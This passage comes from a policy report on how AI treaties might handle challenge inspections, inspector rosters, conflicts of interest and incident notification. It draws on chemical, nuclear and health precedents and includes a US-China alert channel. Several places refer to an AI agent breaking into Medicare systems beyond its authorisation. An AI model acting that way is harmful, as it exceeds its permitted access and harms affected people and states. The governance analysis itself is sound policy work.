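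Once the host admits inspectors, it must allow as much access as its constitutional rules on property and searches permit. It can protect national security through a procedure called managed access, but if it withholds something, it must try to resolve the compliance concern in another way. The convention forbids hosts to use these protections to hide a violation, but inspectors who are refused entry to a room may struggle to tell whether the host is protecting its security or hiding a violation.

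The United States kept more freedom to refuse inspections than the Chemical Weapons Convention gives it. A 1998 law lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten US national security interests. It also requires the government to obtain a criminal search warrant if a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection. If a president used the veto, the US could be in breach of the convention while following its own law. Congress could attach both conditions to an AI treaty. If a developer then refused entry, the government would have to show a judge probable cause.

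### The Test-Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 reverses the voting rule. If a member suspects a secret nuclear explosion, it can request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council must decide within 96 hours, and at least 30 members must vote in favour, so abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against. Lawyers call this a "green light" procedure.

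The treaty makes an inspection hard to start, but if the Council approves one, the host must admit the team, which should arrive within six days of the request. The team sends a progress report within 25 days of the approval. Stopping the inspection is then fairly hard, because it continues unless a majority of all Council members vote within 72 hours to end it.

No host has ever had to obey the inspection rules of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. Its timetable would also be too slow for AI, since a developer that wanted to destroy its logs would finish long before inspectors arrived on the sixth day. Inspectors who arrive that late can still find evidence of an underground explosion, which leaves a cavity and can leak radioactive gases for weeks.

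### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have accused one another of violations many times, but they have asked the OPCW for ad hoc missions instead. It has carried out such missions in relation to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain.

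Requesting an inspection is risky for the accuser. It must hand over information that may reveal how its intelligence services learned of the site. The Council later reviews whether the request was an abuse, and can consider making the accuser pay. If the host has used its five days to clean up, inspectors may find nothing, and the host can then cite their report as proof of innocence. The host can also respond with a request of its own.

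Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that, for political reasons, states do not invoke challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. States seem likely to be just as reluctant when the violator is itself a great power. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero published in November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine. The next step it urged was for the OPCW to identify those responsible.

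In most chemical cases, the victim state also has an easier option. It can invite the OPCW onto its own territory, as Britain did in 2018, and inspectors can identify the chemical from samples taken there. This would help less with AI, because most of the evidence may be in the host state, as it was after the Medicare breach. An affected state would therefore have more need for a right to challenge the host, but it might not use that right against a country that supplies its AI models and perhaps its defence.

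### What the AI drafts would require

Early proposals for AI treaties often postponed these questions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on training AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power, but left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

Two newer drafts, neither adopted by any government, contain actual rules of entry. Both come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers voting in Article III, challenge inspections in Article X and withdrawal in Article XV. *An International Agreement to Prevent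 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) uses much of the same wording but has a very different balance of power.

| Clause | Model treaty from the book's website | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A 15-member Executive Council: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | An Executive Council that begins with only the United States and China |
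| Approval of an inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Entry | Within 24 hours of the call for an inspection | Within 24 hours of the call for an inspection |
| Inspectors | The host and the requesting state must both approve them | The host and the requesting state must both approve them |
| Annual limit | 20 in each country, unless a majority changes it | 20 in each country, unless the Council agrees to change it |
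| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | 12 months' notice |

Under the model treaty, eight votes would normally approve an inspection. The great powers have permanent seats on the Council but no veto. Unlike the chemical convention, the treaty lets the accused state take part in the vote, and it requires two-thirds of the Council to be present. A host on the Council could therefore prevent a vote by persuading five other members to stay away, even though it would need seven allies to win one. The drafters could easily fix this by counting absent members as present.

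The November draft gives the United States and China each a right to refuse an inspection of its own territory, and each can also shield a friendly country from inspection. Every other member gives up its right to refuse and gets no vote. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the two countries as the Council's members "initially and perhaps ultimately". Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as realistic because these two countries lead in AI and no agreement would work without them. They also expect each country to monitor the other with its own intelligence services. This may be politically sound, but challenge inspections would mainly bind the countries where the most advanced AI work is not happening.

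The 24-hour deadline is much stricter than the chemical convention's five days. Officials could also search people leaving the site, which the chemical rules do not allow. But the clause covers only people and vehicles, while the most important evidence in a data centre could be sent out over a network or deleted with a command. The clause also has no exception for constitutional limits on searches, so an American court might have less than a day to consider a warrant.

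The limit of 20 inspections could be too low for a large country. The November draft requires monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a suspected site could be as small as a single rented room.

By contrast, the November draft has members accept continuous checks at declared data centres. These can include resident inspectors and cameras. If the coalition's technical body cannot get enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. Medium-sized training runs also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A host could still turn the inspectors away, but it would lose the use of the hardware. This is a clever way to penalise refusal without a new vote each time. Its weakness is that either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so Washington could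 keep an American data centre running.

Neither draft would clearly help a country in Australia's position. An inspection requires credible information about "dangerous AI activities", which the November draft defines as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating superintelligence. Australia might argue that the model behind the Medicare breach should never have existed under the treaty's limits on training, but the harm to Australia would not by itself give it a right to send a team.

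### Why a state would sign

A government that gives up its right to refuse will want something in return. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only countries with internationally certified rules for advanced AI should be able to import the best chips. This pressure would work well on countries that depend on imports, but much less well on the United States, whose companies design most of these chips.

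The November draft would let only members own large numbers of AI chips. It would also allow members to use cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military force against any country that pursues superintelligence, including one that never joined. A treaty is void if a state signed it under an unlawful threat of force. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence, which would make the threat lawful. But many governments would dispute that self-defence extends to bombing a data centre over what it might produce, and a small state could later claim that it had never freely consented.

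Leaving would be difficult too. Under both drafts, a country must give a year's notice, remove or disable its large chip clusters during that year, and accept that other states may still act against it afterwards. By comparison, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice.

### Inspections triggered by data

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, propose a new inspection body with a global monitoring network. The network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with technical readings that operators share voluntarily. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government would have to accuse the United States or China.

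The proposal borrows from the Test-Ban Treaty, which provides for a network of 337 monitoring facilities. But under that treaty only a state can request an inspection, however suspicious the readings are. The IAEA is a closer precedent because its staff can decide to make a visit, though an automatic trigger would go further by removing even their discretion.

One advantage is that states would argue about the threshold before anyone knew which country would cross it, which should be easier than voting on a named suspect. The Council in the MIRI drafts can also propose an inspection based on its own analysts' work, so no individual state has to make the accusation, but its members still have to vote knowing which country is suspected.

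The main technical difficulty is deciding what counts as an anomaly. A data centre may use far more power simply because it has started serving a popular new model. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that rough energy measurements may detect only large violations, and that an operator could mask its consumption or put a data centre inside a power plant. If the threshold is low, inspectors will waste many visits and hosts will lose patience, but if it is high, a careful violator can stay below it.

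The host would also control much of the data. It could not easily falsify another country's export records, but it could withhold figures from its own electricity grid, and its companies could decline to share readings. A state that wanted to avoid inspections could therefore withhold the data that would trigger one, rather than refuse inspectors entry. The proposal would need a rule that treats missing data as an anomaly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers and the terms of access for later work.

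Computing anomalies would be a poor trigger for incident response. One agent researching medical spending uses little power for a data centre, so no grid monitor would have noticed the Medicare breach. The trigger could instead be a confirmed break-in by an AI agent on another country's computers.

### A suspected data centre in Nevada

Suppose a whistleblower tells Brazil about an undeclared data centre in Nevada, where an American company is training a prohibited model. Brazil and the United States both belong to the treaty, and Brazil requests a challenge inspection at 9 a.m. on Monday.

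Under the model treaty, the Council might first spend 24 hours looking for consensus, as the draft seems to require for matters of substance. On Tuesday morning, the United States votes no but eight other members vote yes, and the team has a right to enter by 9 a.m. on Wednesday.

Washington can still obstruct the inspection. Before the vote, it can ask five friendly governments to stay away, depriving the Council of its quorum. After the vote, it can object to the proposed inspectors, unless it has already approved a long enough list. The company can refuse entry and make the government seek a warrant. By Wednesday, the company may also have stopped the training run, moved the model to another site over the network and wiped the machines. The inspectors would then find several thousand undeclared chips, which would prove one violation, but they might never learn what the company had trained.

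Under the November 2025 draft, the United States can block the inspection on Monday by withholding its agreement. If it would rather not be seen to block the inspection, it can delay it. The draft's separate procedure for raising concerns gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Brazil can argue that it may request an inspection without using this procedure, but the United States can reply that Brazil should wait for the answer. The draft also sets no deadline for the Council's decision. If the United States agrees, China must also agree before the 24-hour clock starts.

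The result is very different if the United States complains about a data centre in Brazil. Under the model treaty, Brazil could lobby the other members of the Council, and might have a seat itself. Under the November draft, Brazil would have no vote, and would have to open the site the next day if China agreed with the United States.

### Should the host keep a right to refuse?

The best argument for keeping the right to refuse is that important states may not join without it. A treaty that allows some refusals but includes the United States and China is worth more than a stricter one that neither signs. The United States insisted on a national security exclusion in its nuclear agreement and wrote one into its chemical weapons law. It would probably want at least as much protection for AI, because a single copied file could give a rival the product of years of work.

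Hosts also have reasonable fears of abuse. A rival could request inspections to interrupt a company's work or learn how its data centres operate. Intelligence agencies and armed forces also use large computers, and the November draft already allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. The chemical convention lets the Council reject frivolous requests, but a host would have only 12 hours to convince 31 governments.

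However, a host with a right to refuse is most likely to use it when the inspection matters most, because that is when its own company has the most to lose. Refusals would also be hard to interpret. If refusing is normal and lawful, innocent hosts will refuse too, in order to protect their secrets, and other states will learn little from it. A refusal that breaches a treaty looks much more suspicious, because innocent hosts then have a strong reason to let inspectors in.

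Refusal may also do more damage in AI than in other fields. Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to verify an AI agreement, five of which need no permission from the suspected country. Four (satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence) mainly help to find large data centres and the chips inside them. The fifth is whistleblowers, who may know much more, but no government can count on one coming forward. To find out what a developer did, inspectors usually need interviews, documents and perhaps code, all of which require access.

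The case against an unlimited right to refuse is stronger than the case for it, but a total ban on refusals would probably fail, either because the leading AI states stayed out or because they wrote exceptions into their own laws. A narrow right to refuse would be more realistic. A host that used it would have to do so within hours, give its reasons and offer another way to answer the team's question. It would also have to accept a consequence fixed in advance, such as switching off the chips concerned.

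Hosts could accept a duty, with no exceptions, to order the developer to preserve its logs, model versions and messages as soon as a request arrives, while the two sides argue about entry. This would reveal nothing to foreigners and require no visas or export licences. It would also remove much of the benefit of delaying entry. The challenge-inspection clauses in the two MIRI drafts do not include such a duty, although a government would probably accept it more easily than anything they do include.

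## Who serves on a team that is assembled only when needed?

A sending body with no inspectors of its own has to assemble a team after the request arrives, and most such bodies call people up from a roster. Host consent also affects who serves, because under several treaties a host that must accept an inspection can still reject individual inspectors.

### From nomination to call-up

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which investigates alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, has no permanent inspectors. Its procedures come from guidelines in the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989). Governments nominate specialists, known as qualified experts, and describe their training and experience. Governments also propose senior consultants, who advise the Secretary-General on whether the nominees are good enough and how to combine them into teams.

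The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) maintains the roster. New members can attend an online briefing, then a basic course of up to two weeks that ends with a practice investigation. Specialist courses cover skills such as interviewing witnesses and shipping infectious samples. According to UNODA's newsletter for roster members, *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2025), the only course members must take before the UN will send them into the field covers first aid, safe road travel and how to cope with detention.

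Few people can take that course at a time. UNODA trained 20 experts in November 2024, 12 in October 2025 and 11 in May 2026, the sixth time it ran the course. If each of the six courses had about 15 places, they would have trained about 90 people in total, or one in seven of the roster, although others may have taken the course for different UN work.

When a mission begins, the Secretary-General appoints the experts directly and notifies them in the way agreed with the governments that nominated them. The guidelines recommend choosing core teams in advance so their members can train together. The UN provides the money and resources the experts need to work independently, and they have the same legal immunities as other experts on UN missions. They must keep their findings confidential until the final report, in which each may add a personal view.

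One weakness is that the guidelines don't oblige employers to release anyone. This would be a bigger problem for an AI roster, because its members might work for companies that compete with the developer under investigation. Those companies would also want to keep their best security staff if the incident threatened them too.

A list can also be long but include too few people who would actually come. In November 2024 the Mechanism had 638 qualified experts, but UNODA was in communication with only 56% of them, even though it counted anyone who had answered just one annual test call or joined one event since December 2021. Governments can ask for the results of the test calls and replace people who never reply.

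The roster also depends on donors. In January 2026 UNODA warned that partners' tight budgets made funding for the year less predictable. It still held three courses by mid-July, with money from Canada, Britain, Spain and the German public health institute, according to the July issue of UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). It had also planned a pilot simulation exercise in Italy for the week ending 4 December.

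### Borrowing from institutions, states and companies

Health agencies avoid the problem of getting experts released from their jobs by recruiting the institutions that employ them. The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates, asks universities, public health institutes and other partners to lend staff during an outbreak. Institutions that join the network have already accepted that their staff will sometimes be away. They usually keep paying salaries, while WHO covers travel and living costs.

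The University of Texas Medical Branch's *GOARN Marks 25 Years of Advancing Global Health Emergency Preparedness and Response* (2025) gives figures that average about 20 experts per emergency. Many deployments are much smaller. WHO's *GOARN timeline* records four experts for a polio outbreak in Papua New Guinea in 2018 and six for measles in the Pacific islands in 2019. For COVID-19, 72 people carried out 89 missions in the region, so some went more than once. An AI team might also rely on the same few people.

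WHO also has agreements with nine outside partners that keep their own lists of screened and trained candidates. According to WHO's *Standby Partners*, the partner pays the core costs of a deployment and handles most of the administration. This suits a small organisation, but the partner chooses the candidates.

The IAEA's Response and Assistance Network (RANET) relies on whole teams that governments register in advance, along with their equipment, for tasks such as measuring radiation or treating patients. After a country asks for help, the IAEA may first send a fact-finding mission, then match registered teams and equipment to the need, as the IAEA's *International assistance* explains. Some specialists can advise from their own country, which would also suit an AI team that mainly needs to read logs.

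Registering a team doesn't guarantee that it will be sent. When the United Arab Emirates joined RANET, Hit 96.7's *UAE helps strengthen international nuclear emergency response* reported that any assistance would still have to go through the UAE's own approval process. An AI mission that borrowed national experts would therefore need consent from the governments that lend them as well as from the host.

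Under the treaty behind RANET, the country that asked for help must also deal with claims for damage the visiting team causes, and compensate the lending state if team members are injured or killed. States can opt out of this clause. A country that needs help after a nuclear accident has good reason to accept these terms, but the United States would have much less reason to accept them for a foreign team that had come to investigate an American company for Australia's benefit.

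The EU Cybersecurity Reserve, created by a law that took effect in 2025, uses private security companies. They commit staff in advance to help member states, EU institutions and some partner countries with serious cyber incidents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received €36 million to run the reserve over three years. If the companies aren't needed for an emergency, they can use their contracted time for preparation, such as testing a hospital's defences.

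| Roster | What is on it | Size | Who pays | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's Mechanism | Individual experts and laboratories | 649 experts, 139 consultants and 102 laboratories in July 2026 (UNODA) | The UN for missions, donors for most training | No mission since 2013 |
| GOARN | Institutions that lend staff | More than 310 institutions (UTMB) | Usually the institution for salaries and WHO for travel | More than 3,600 experts sent to over 175 emergencies in 114 countries since 2000 |
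| RANET | National teams and equipment | 43 countries by March 2024 (Hit 96.7) | The lending state, or the host if they agree on repayment | Teams from eight states practised in Romania in June 2025; recent real requests for equipment (IAEA) |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Security companies under contract | €36 million over three years | The EU | Began in 2025 |

GOARN has by far the best record, but nearly all its hosts wanted help. The Secretary-General's Mechanism is closer to an AI inspection because its findings can incriminate a government, but it has rarely been used. Even its last mission, to Syria in 2013, borrowed its inspectors from the OPCW and WHO. The EU's contracts are probably the best model for getting scarce technical staff quickly, since a company that has already sold their time cannot easily refuse to release them. But some of those companies may also sell services to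 AI developers.

### The host's say over names

The IAEA must get a state's approval for each inspector it wants to use there. Under the standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, the agency sends the person's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to answer. Under the optional Additional Protocol, a state is considered to have accepted an inspector if it doesn't object within three months. A state can withdraw its approval later, as Iran did in 2023 with several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the IAEA's director general can take the matter to the agency's governing board, but the board cannot force the state to admit an inspector it has rejected.

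The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter about timing. The OPCW sends its members a list of inspectors, and a state that objects to someone must do so in writing within 30 days. It can also object later, but that objection takes effect only after another 30 days. Once a state has received notice of an inspection, it may not remove anyone named for that team, so a host cannot wait to learn who is coming and then reject them.

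The 1989 guidelines for the Secretary-General's Mechanism give the host no veto over individual experts. The host may attach an observer to the team, provided the observer does not delay or disrupt the work. But the Secretary-General still needs the host to admit the mission, so the host can bargain over who serves on the team.

A host can limit what a team is able to discover by rejecting particular inspectors. If only three people on a roster of AI inspectors know how to trace an agent's actions through a particular developer's logging system, the host can reject those three, accept everyone else and still say truthfully that it has admitted inspectors. An AI agreement could prevent this by requiring each state to accept a minimum number of people in every specialty before any inspection is planned.

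Nationality is another difficulty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, bars nationals of both the requesting state and the host from the inspection team. This protects the team's neutrality, and other countries have plenty of seismologists. Applied to AI, the same rule would exclude every American from inspections in the United States. While the June export directive was in force, only Americans could have used Anthropic's two restricted models, so a team chosen under the test-ban rule would have had no member who could legally use them.

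One solution is to let host nationals operate the system while foreign members choose the tests, watch and write the findings. The foreign members would have to be skilled enough to notice if a host national ran the wrong test, and the host would have to let them see the results.

### Who inspects under existing treaties

Arms control has two main models. States can send their own officials to inspect each other, or they can give the job to an international institution. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues counted how often treaties used each model, using a database at Uppsala University that covers 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015.

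Of the 61 mechanisms in two-country treaties, 58 (95%) used inspectors from the parties. In the other 38, which were in treaties with more members, the parties inspected each other in 53% of cases, a body created by the treaty did so in 26%, and an existing outside organisation in 21%. Using the same data, Andersson Sundén and colleagues combine the last two groups as institutional inspectors and find them in 47.4% of multilateral mechanisms and 4.9% of bilateral ones.

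They explain the difference by numbers and trust. Two governments can manage visits to each other, but a hundred would struggle to coordinate visits between every pair. A neutral organisation's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. This advantage seems to matter most when someone suspects a violation. Institutions carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they ran only 21% of all mechanisms.

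These numbers describe what treaties provided for, which can differ a lot from what inspectors did. For example, no state has used the chemical convention's challenge inspection. Thirteen cases is also a small sample, and several mechanisms can come from one treaty, so the 99 mechanisms are not independent choices.

If AI follows this pattern, an agreement between only the United States and China would probably rely on their own officials and need no international roster. An affected state such as Australia would need an institution, because it has no inspections to offer in return. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight between governments and AI labs while building an international inspectorate for later. That order may be practical, but their data on states inspecting other states is weak evidence for how a government should oversee a private company.

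### Skills and pay

An AI team's skills depend on its task. To check a limit on computing power, it needs people who can identify chips and compare them with an inventory. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that such an inventory would cover processors, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. To investigate something like the Medicare breach, the team would need mostly people who can reconstruct events from digital records. A team of 12 for that kind of incident might look like this:

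| Role | People | Where most candidates work now |
|---|---|---|
| Leader and deputy | 2 | International agencies, diplomatic services, accident investigation |
| Log and network forensics | 3 | Security companies, police, national cyber agencies |
| Engineers who build and run AI agents | 2 | AI developers |
| Model testing | 2 | Government AI institutes, non-profit evaluators, AI developers |
| Chips and data centres | 1 | Cloud companies, chip makers |
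| Interviewing staff | 1 | Police, accident investigation |
| Host-country law, including export controls | 1 | Law firms, government |

The engineers who build agents are likely to be the hardest to recruit. Forensic specialists can establish that an agent sent a particular command to a Medicare server, but someone who has trained such agents is more likely to understand why it did so and to know which internal records the company has left out of its account. Existing rosters won't supply enough of these engineers soon. In its request for nominations at the end of 2024, UNODA listed artificial intelligence among the fields in which it wanted more experts, along with investigative interviewing and the management of evidence and data.

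Pay makes it even harder to recruit permanent staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salary of an IAEA or OPCW inspector at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and say that a senior machine learning engineer at a leading developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even $500,000 is almost four times the top inspector salary. Arms control agencies can recruit chemists and nuclear engineers partly because they have fewer lucrative alternatives.

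A roster reduces this problem because each engineer serves only briefly. A sending body could pay 12 engineers who earn $500,000 a year their full salaries for a one-month mission at about $42,000 each, or $500,000 in total. If they each earned $3 million a year, the total would be $3 million. That is a lot for a UN office that depends on donors, but small compared with the cost of a serious AI incident.

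The pay might not attract the best candidates. Experts on the panels that monitor UN sanctions work as consultants for the length of the panel's mandate, and some have complained that the contract terms make it harder to recruit good people. An engineer might also worry that inspecting a developer will ruin any chance of working there.

### Conflicts of interest

A team member who works for the developer under investigation has an obvious conflict of interest, and the sending body can exclude that person. Employees of a rival developer are a harder case. They may know where to look, but their employer would benefit from a damning report and from anything they learned about the other company's methods. A developer could reasonably refuse to show its training code to a competitor's engineer, even one who had signed a confidentiality agreement.

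Former employees may still own shares in the developer, or have signed agreements that limit what they can say about it. Academics and non-profit evaluators often depend on developers for research money or early access to models. Future jobs are harder to check than any of these ties, because an inspector who hopes to join OpenAI next year has nothing to declare yet.

An AI roster could start from WHO's practice with food additives, another field with large commercial interests. WHO staff and an external referee reviewed applications for its 2026–2030 roster of toxicologists and epidemiologists, and selected experts must declare their interests before taking part in meetings. An AI roster should require these declarations before each mission. An expert with shares in Anthropic might be a good choice to investigate a Chinese company's model, or might want that company to fail.

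Secondment, in which an employer lends someone and goes on paying them, is the cheapest way to get skilled people, but it leaves them dependent on that employer for their salary and next promotion. The UN learned this in Iraq during the 1990s, when governments lent it most of its weapons inspectors. In 1999 press reports revealed that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq, which badly damaged the commission that ran them. Its successor employed its inspectors directly as UN staff. An AI mission could also borrow people, but it should pay them itself while they serve and forbid them to report to their employer.

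Cooling-off periods require a gap between working for a developer and inspecting it, or between inspecting it and taking a job there. The EU's check on outside evaluators' contracts goes back at least 12 months. A year is probably long enough for an engineer's knowledge of unreleased models to lose much of its commercial value, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. But the engineer's skills also become outdated as capabilities change, so a cooling-off period of three or four years would produce inspectors who are independent but less useful.

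A ban on joining a developer afterwards doesn't have this drawback, but it would deter applicants unless the sending body paid them for the jobs they had to turn down. Few engineers would accept a year's ban in return for a month's work. A narrower rule could bar them only from joining the company they had inspected.

Mixed teams can limit the role of experts who have conflicts of interest. An engineer from a rival company could explain how agent systems normally work, without seeing the developer's files or drafting conclusions. Independent members would examine the files. This takes longer, since they have to relay questions to the engineer without revealing secrets. As another useful safeguard, the Secretary-General's Mechanism lets each expert add a personal view to the report, so a member who thinks a colleague has protected a company can say so publicly.

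### How many names a roster needs

Suppose, for illustration, that a mission needs 12 people. When called, 30% of the roster can leave their jobs in time, the host accepts 80% of those, and 70% of those accepted have no serious conflict of interest. Each person on the roster then has a 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.168 chance of being able to serve, or about one in six. The roster therefore needs 72 people to supply 12 on average (12 / 0.168 = 71.4).

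An average is a poor target, because a roster of 72 would fall short on more than four missions in ten. Other assumptions also change the answer a great deal:

| Situation | Names needed |
|---|---|
| 12 people on average | 72 |
| 12 people on nine missions out of ten | About 97 |
| 12 people on 99 missions out of 100 | About 125 |
| The requesting state can also reject people, and accepts 80% | 90 on average |
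| A strict conflict rule leaves 40% of people eligible, not 70% | 125 on average |
| Only 15% can leave their jobs, because the incident affects their employers too | 143 on average |

The fourth row matters because both MIRI treaty drafts also let the requesting state reject inspectors. The assumed availability of 30% may be too high, because UNODA was in touch with only 56% of its experts, and many people who answer an email could not leave home the same week.

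Finding enough people in scarce specialties is a bigger problem than finding enough people overall. Suppose the team needs two engineers who build agents, and only 10% of such engineers are free of conflicts because almost all of them work for developers. The roster would then need 84 of these engineers to fill the two posts on average, which is more than the 72 names needed for the whole team in the basic case. Relaxing the conflict rule for these two posts, with the limited role described above, would help far more than adding another hundred names to the roster.

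The calculation also treats each person's chances as independent, which they won't be. If half of a 100-name roster were American and a host rejected all Americans, the remaining 50 would supply only about 10 people on average, even if the host accepted all 50. A roster therefore needs several nationalities within each specialty. Even a roster that is geographically balanced overall could draw all its chip experts from one country.

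Keeping 97 people ready would require continuous training. Training them all once would take more than three years at two courses a year with 15 places each, which is roughly the pace of UNODA's compulsory training. By then, much of what the first group had learned about AI systems would be out of date.

### A small standing core

The IAEA's emergency centre has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby, according to Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*, and it can call on RANET for national teams. The permanent staff operate around the clock, so it is already clear who is in charge when a response begins.

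An AI body could start with four permanent staff: a mission leader, a forensic analyst, a lawyer and someone to manage the roster and protect sensitive material. If all four could always go, the roster would have to supply only eight others. A roster of 48 names would supply eight people on average, and one of about 68 would supply at least eight on nine missions out of ten. The four salaries would total $520,000 a year at the top of the inspectors' range, or $2 million at the low end of senior AI engineers' pay.

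Permanent inspectors could do useful work between missions, which answers the usual objection that they may have nothing to inspect. The Secretary-General's Mechanism has gone 13 years without a mission, and four idle specialists would soon leave for better-paid work. To stay occupied, they could run exercises, update conflict-of-interest records and arrange visas in advance. They could also build a public database of model releases, incidents and chip shipments, as Krawec proposes, which would not require consent from any state or developer. IAEA analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day maintaining a similar database, so this would leave plenty of time for other work.

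A better objection is that a host can easily break up a small core by rejecting one of its members. If a host has an 80% chance of accepting each of the four members, independently of the others, it has only a 41% chance of accepting all four. The core would need advance approval from the United States, China and any other country likely to host a mission, and each post would need a trained substitute. Those governments might approve the core more readily than an inspection, since approving four names does not commit them to admitting anyone.

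The permanent staff would also need to keep their skills current. The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years, which brings in new people but, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note, also loses expertise. An AI specialist who spent seven years away from technical work would be badly out of date. Contracts of two or three years would suit the forensic analyst. The mission leader and the lawyer, whose skills go out of date more slowly, could stay longer and preserve the lessons of earlier missions.

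## How does a team get from a request to the site?

Even with a full roster and a host that has agreed in principle, a sending body has to complete several steps before its team can enter a building. Someone can delay the team at each step.

| Step | What has to happen | Who can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that an AI system has caused or threatens harm | The developer, which usually has the fullest records |
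| Notification | The affected state finds out | The developer or the host government |
| Escalation | Someone decides that the incident needs an international response | Whoever classifies the incident |
| Request or offer | A state asks for a team or accepts an offer of one | The affected state, if it fears offending the host; the host, by not answering |
| Terms of reference | The parties fix the mission's purpose, scope, powers and reporting | The host or the sending body |
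| Status agreement | The host grants immunities and settles the team's legal position | The host's foreign and justice ministries |
| Visas and equipment | People and tools cross the border | Immigration, customs and export officials |
| Arrival | The team travels from the airport to the site | The developer, the data-centre operator or local authorities |

### Detection and notification

In the Medicare case, detection and notification took up most of the time. Australian officials got their technical briefing 96 days after the breach of 18 June, and for the first 84 of those days OpenAI had not told them about the breach. A team ready to leave on the day of notification would have saved Australia 12 days at most.

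Developers control these steps because they have most of the early evidence. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this "detection asymmetry" and points out that developers also have the least incentive to report what they see. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) adds that independent evaluators do little to check developers' own tests and monitoring. Incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, according to *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025.

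A warning can also go to the wrong place, as when OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox. The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the treaty behind the IAEA's RANET network, requires each member to name a contact point that is available at all hours and has authority to request and accept help. Governments could copy this for AI at little cost, and require developers to use the listed contacts.

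### The US-China channel

The most prominent attempt to organise notification is between the United States and China. On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Six days later, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a separate dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

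The channel was still not operational in mid-November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* adds that China's official summary promised greater cooperation on AI. Neither report mentions the channel opening. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

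It is also unclear whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line, questions the investor Stephen Wu raised in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

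Triolo also said that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. Triolo is right that a government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it. But Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, would not wait for those rules. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, they argue that building the channel will take time and that the risks are growing quickly. Existing lines are poor substitutes even when a government has information to share. The two countries' defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after crises in 1999 and 2001. Karson and Koh recommend putting civilian agencies with technical staff at each end and using the channel regularly between emergencies.

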